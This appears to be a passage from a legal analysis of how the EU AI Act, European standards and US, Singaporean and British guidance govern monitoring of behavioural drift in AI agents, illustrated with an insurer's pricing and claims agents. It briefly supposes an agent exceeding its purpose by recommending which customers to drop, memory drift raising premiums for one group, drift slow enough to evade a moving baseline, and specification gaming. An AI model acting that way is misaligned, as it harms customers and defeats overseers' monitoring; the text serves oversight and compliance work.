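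The Digital Policy Alert database lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems under Section A of Annex I, which includes machinery and medical devices. This is hard to reconcile with the postponement, because Article 72 monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that will not bind providers of those systems until 2028. The discrepancy does not affect the pricing agent, but the two articles may already apply to manufacturers of Section A products.

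Systems already in use may remain exempt for longer. Article 111, in the form adopted in 2024, exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. If the Omnibus only moves that cut-off, an insurer that deployed its pricing agent in November 2027 could remain outside the duties for years. Drift caused by the agent's memory would probably not count as a design change, so the agent could behave quite differently and still be exempt. Replacing the model is more likely to count, but the insurer would have to know that the vendor had replaced it.

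### When drift becomes a substantial modification

A provider must assess whether a high-risk system conforms with the Act before deployment, and again after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to the system, after it goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the purpose the provider assessed. For the pricing agent, the insurer would carry out the new assessment without an outside body.

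Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change. An agent that picks tools from a documented list, or learns from the text of the current session, is behaving as its provider foresaw, as long as the provider tested and documented that behaviour. Learning that updates the model's weights after deployment may count as a substantial modification if the assessment did not cover it. Emergent drift, such as new ways of combining tools or a memory that gradually shifts the agent's conduct, is the hardest to classify.

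Applied to the pricing agent, the definition gives results like these:

| Change | Foreseen in the assessment? | Effect | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More older people apply | The agent itself has not changed | Accuracy may fall | No, but the insurer must still respond |
| The vendor replaces the model, which passes the documented tests | Yes | Compliance unaffected | No |
| The vendor replaces the model unannounced, and accuracy falls below the declared level | No | Compliance affected | Yes |
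| Accumulated notes push up premiums for one group | Probably not | Risk of discrimination rises | Probably |
| The agent starts recommending which customers to drop | No | Its conduct no longer matches its purpose | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the provider's documents define the intended purpose, and an agent that exceeds that purpose has not obviously modified it. But the new recommendations could also affect accuracy or human oversight, and the case would then meet the definition by the other route.

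For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts only changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A general warning that the agent's behaviour may change does not meet this requirement. The insurer could instead write that the vendor may replace the model if the new one prices 500 test applications within agreed limits. The insurer would also have to set limits for different groups of applicants, since a good average could hide unfair premiums for some of them.

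The Act requires a provider to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and the insurer can use that figure as a threshold. Suppose the insurer declares that 95% of the agent's proposed premiums are within 5% of an actuary's figure, and checks 200 premiums a week. Random variation has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a week at 93% is only weak evidence that accuracy has fallen. A week at 90% is more than three standard deviations below the declared level and needs an investigation.

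The definition refers to the initial conformity assessment, so the insurer should compare each result with a fixed baseline from that assessment. Ten updates that each cut half a percentage point would lower the agent's accuracy from 95% to 90%.

### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements, and so cannot be placed on the EU market. They argue that a provider must show that its agent stays within the behaviour the provider assessed. A provider that cannot detect departures from that behaviour cannot show that human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and post-market monitoring meet the Act's requirements, or tell a substantial modification from random variation.

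This does not make untraceable drift a substantial modification in itself, because the definition requires an actual change with an actual effect, and a missing record proves neither. Nannini and colleagues' conclusion rests on the provider's other duties, and its strength depends on what "untraceable" means.

Their conclusion is persuasive if the provider cannot detect the drift at all. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify possible substantial modifications, and Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate continuing compliance. If an agent's records made both tasks impossible, the agent would be defective before any customer received it.

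The conclusion is weaker if the provider detects a change but cannot find its cause. Suppose the weekly check shows that accuracy has fallen to 90%, and nobody can tell whether the model or the agent's memory caused the drop. The insurer still knows enough to suspend the agent and reassess it. But if the agent has only begun calling its tools in a different order, and tests show that it still meets every requirement, the unexplained change does not satisfy the definition.

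The Act requires logging appropriate to the system's purpose and monitoring proportionate to its risks. A more defensible reading is that the provider must be able to detect changes large enough to affect compliance. Detecting every change would also be impossible, since a slow enough change can evade a moving baseline and a small one can be lost in ordinary variation. An agent that keeps no usable record of its memory or tool calls would still fail the narrower requirement.

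Nannini and colleagues describe the essential requirements as already binding, but they wrote in April 2026, before the Omnibus postponed those requirements. They also cite Rath's work on agent drift as an empirical study, although its figures come from simulated workflows.

They see a deeper problem in EU product law, which treats a modification as a single event. Under the European Commission's *Blue Guide*, which explains that law but is not binding, a software update creates a new product if it meets three conditions. The update must change the product's functions or performance in an unanticipated way, it must change the hazard or increase the risk, and the modified product must then be made available or put into service. When an agent's behaviour drifts gradually, the change has no obvious date, and nobody distributes the agent again.

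Article 43 of the AI Act removes part of this difficulty. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification even if the same deployer keeps using the system, so the insurer does not need to identify a new release. The insurer still has to decide when the modification occurred. The date of the first confirmed reading outside the declared limits would be workable, although the drift will have begun earlier.

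Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping versioned snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, monitoring its behaviour against the assessed baseline, and reassessing it when drift exceeds a threshold. They also recommend a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets the legal definition. The insurer could use snapshots from January and June to rerun the same applications with each version of the agent's memory and see whether the accumulated notes explain the different premiums.

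### A European standard for quality management

European standards bodies are writing technical standards that would help providers meet these requirements. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply in other ways, but must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

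The draft prEN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, and its clause 9.4 deals with post-market monitoring. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft's public enquiry ended in January 2026, and that the standards bodies aimed to finish the delayed drafts in the last quarter of that year. The finished standard would give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, and that presumption would cover only quality management. Separate drafts deal with logging, human oversight and accuracy.

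ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act because the Commission has not cited it for this purpose. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, also state that it does not cover all the Act's quality management requirements. Nannini and colleagues say that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation while prEN 18286 manages risks to people outside it, but this overstates the difference because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment. An insurer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse its alarm procedures and records, but it must check them against the Act separately.

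### Guidance in the United States, Singapore and Britain

Public guidance outside the EU covers more uses than the Act's high-risk list, but most of it is voluntary. The main examples are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the US federal memorandum M-25-21, Singapore's framework for agentic AI, and *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

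| Source | Whom it covers | Monitoring in use | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Required, once the postponed duties apply | Logging function and monitoring plan required |
| NIST framework | Any organisation | Advised | Testing and planning advised |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies using high-impact AI | Required | Testing and impact assessment required |
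| Singapore's framework | Any organisation using agents | Advised | Testing advised |
| FCA publication | Regulated financial firms in the UK | Advised, on top of binding duties to customers | Governance advised |

NIST published its framework in January 2023 and organised it around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations monitor a system's functionality and behaviour in production under "measure", and carry out plans for monitoring, overriding and retiring it under "manage". The framework does not prohibit deployment without these plans, but a law can give such guidance more force. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, before the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

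NIST's framework predates the widespread use of agents. In February 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Nannini and colleagues present as a response to the difficulty of controlling agents' identities and access rights. Its request for information also covered data poisoning and specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its goal as written but not as intended. A request for information creates no duties, so the insurer cannot yet treat the initiative as a standard to monitor against.

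M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, has more force but applies only to federal agencies, and only when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before deployment, then monitor it for poor performance and harm. Unless the agency has a waiver, it must stop using a system that does not meet these minimum practices. A federal agency's AI agent that decided applications for disaster aid would probably be covered, but a private insurer's claims agent would not.

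Singapore's framework, from IMDA, is the most specific to agents of the four. It advises companies to test agents before release and monitor them afterwards, but it is voluntary and makes neither a legal condition of deployment. A company that ignores the framework is still answerable for what its agent does.

The FCA's publication of 19 October 2026 is the most relevant to a British insurer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that it contains 20 case studies and creates no new requirements. The good practices include continuous monitoring, monitoring customers' outcomes, and knowing enough about suppliers to plan for model updates. But the FCA's existing Consumer Duty already requires firms to monitor the outcomes their retail customers receive. A British insurer that never checked whether its agent wrongly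 refused claims could breach that duty without breaking any rule about AI.

According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding how to govern it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that other firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. The FCA now considers that agents need "continuous, conditional assurance", which suggests that permission to use an agent should depend on continuing evidence that it works properly.

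The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey by the FCA and the Bank of England had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The claims agent has more freedom, since it pays small claims itself. The FCA plans to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. The insurer might then have to report an attempted €2,000 payment that the ceiling blocked, so it should log refused actions as well as completed ones.

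In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms and technology providers. The FCA expects firms to understand the controls needed to manage risks "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even if a third party supplies the agent. The FCA intends to assess how agentic products develop over time, and it can fine firms or ban individuals from regulated work if they breach existing rules.
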